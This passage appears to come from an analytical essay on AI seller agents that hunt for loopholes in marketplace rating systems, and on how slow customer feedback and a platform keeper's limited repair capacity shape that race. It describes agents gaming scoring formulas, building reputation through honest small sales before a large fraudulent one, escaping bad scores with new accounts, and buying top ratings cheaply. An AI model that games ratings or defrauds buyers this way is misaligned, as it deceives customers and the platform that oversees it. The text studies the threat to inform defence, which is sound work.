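Testing a trick on real customers takes more than computing, because the seller has to make a sale and wait for the rating. At ten sales a day, 1,000 tests take 100 days, no matter how many ideas the seller's model can produce in an hour. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and barely helps where feedback is missing or late.

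Agents can find some loopholes without dealing with customers. If the platform publishes its scoring formula, an agent can work out in seconds that one extreme rating would ruin an average. But the formula won't tell it how long buyers will wait before they complain about a missing parcel. When searching takes little effort, agents should therefore find weaknesses in the formula first, and weaknesses that depend on people's behavior much later.

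Scarce feedback also preserves some of the difference between populations. A seller that can test only a few ideas has to choose among them, and models are much worse at picking a right answer than at generating one. In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one of 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and sampling more than about 64 answers barely improved the choice. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same when models had to locate items on a screen. With eight samples, the chance that a right answer was among them rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, while the automatic choice among them improved by 0.3 points at best. Copies of one model that each test their most common idea will mostly test the same one, so a mix of models keeps much of its original advantage for loopholes that only customers can confirm.

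An exploit that took almost no effort to find can still be expensive to carry out. To profit from value imbalance, a seller has to complete many honest small sales before the large fraudulent one. A seller that opens a new account to escape a bad score starts again without a reputation. But carrying out an exploit isn't always expensive. On the ERC-8004 registry, one more top rating typically cost six cents or less.

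The keeper's work gets easier more slowly than the sellers'. The keeper can run its own searches, and BenchJack's repairs show that AI can sometimes close loopholes quickly, but someone still has to confirm that a suspected loophole is real and that the repair won't penalize honest sellers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes this imbalance in open-source software, where AI can rapidly multiply bug reports but the capacity to validate them, set priorities, pay for the work and release fixes does not grow automatically. The same-day duplicate reports in Linux added to that load.

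For the rating platform, how quickly sellers find loopholes matters as much as how many they find. A keeper that needs five days per repair can close each of ten loopholes before the next appears if sellers find them over several years, but if they find all ten in one afternoon, the last stays open for 50 days.
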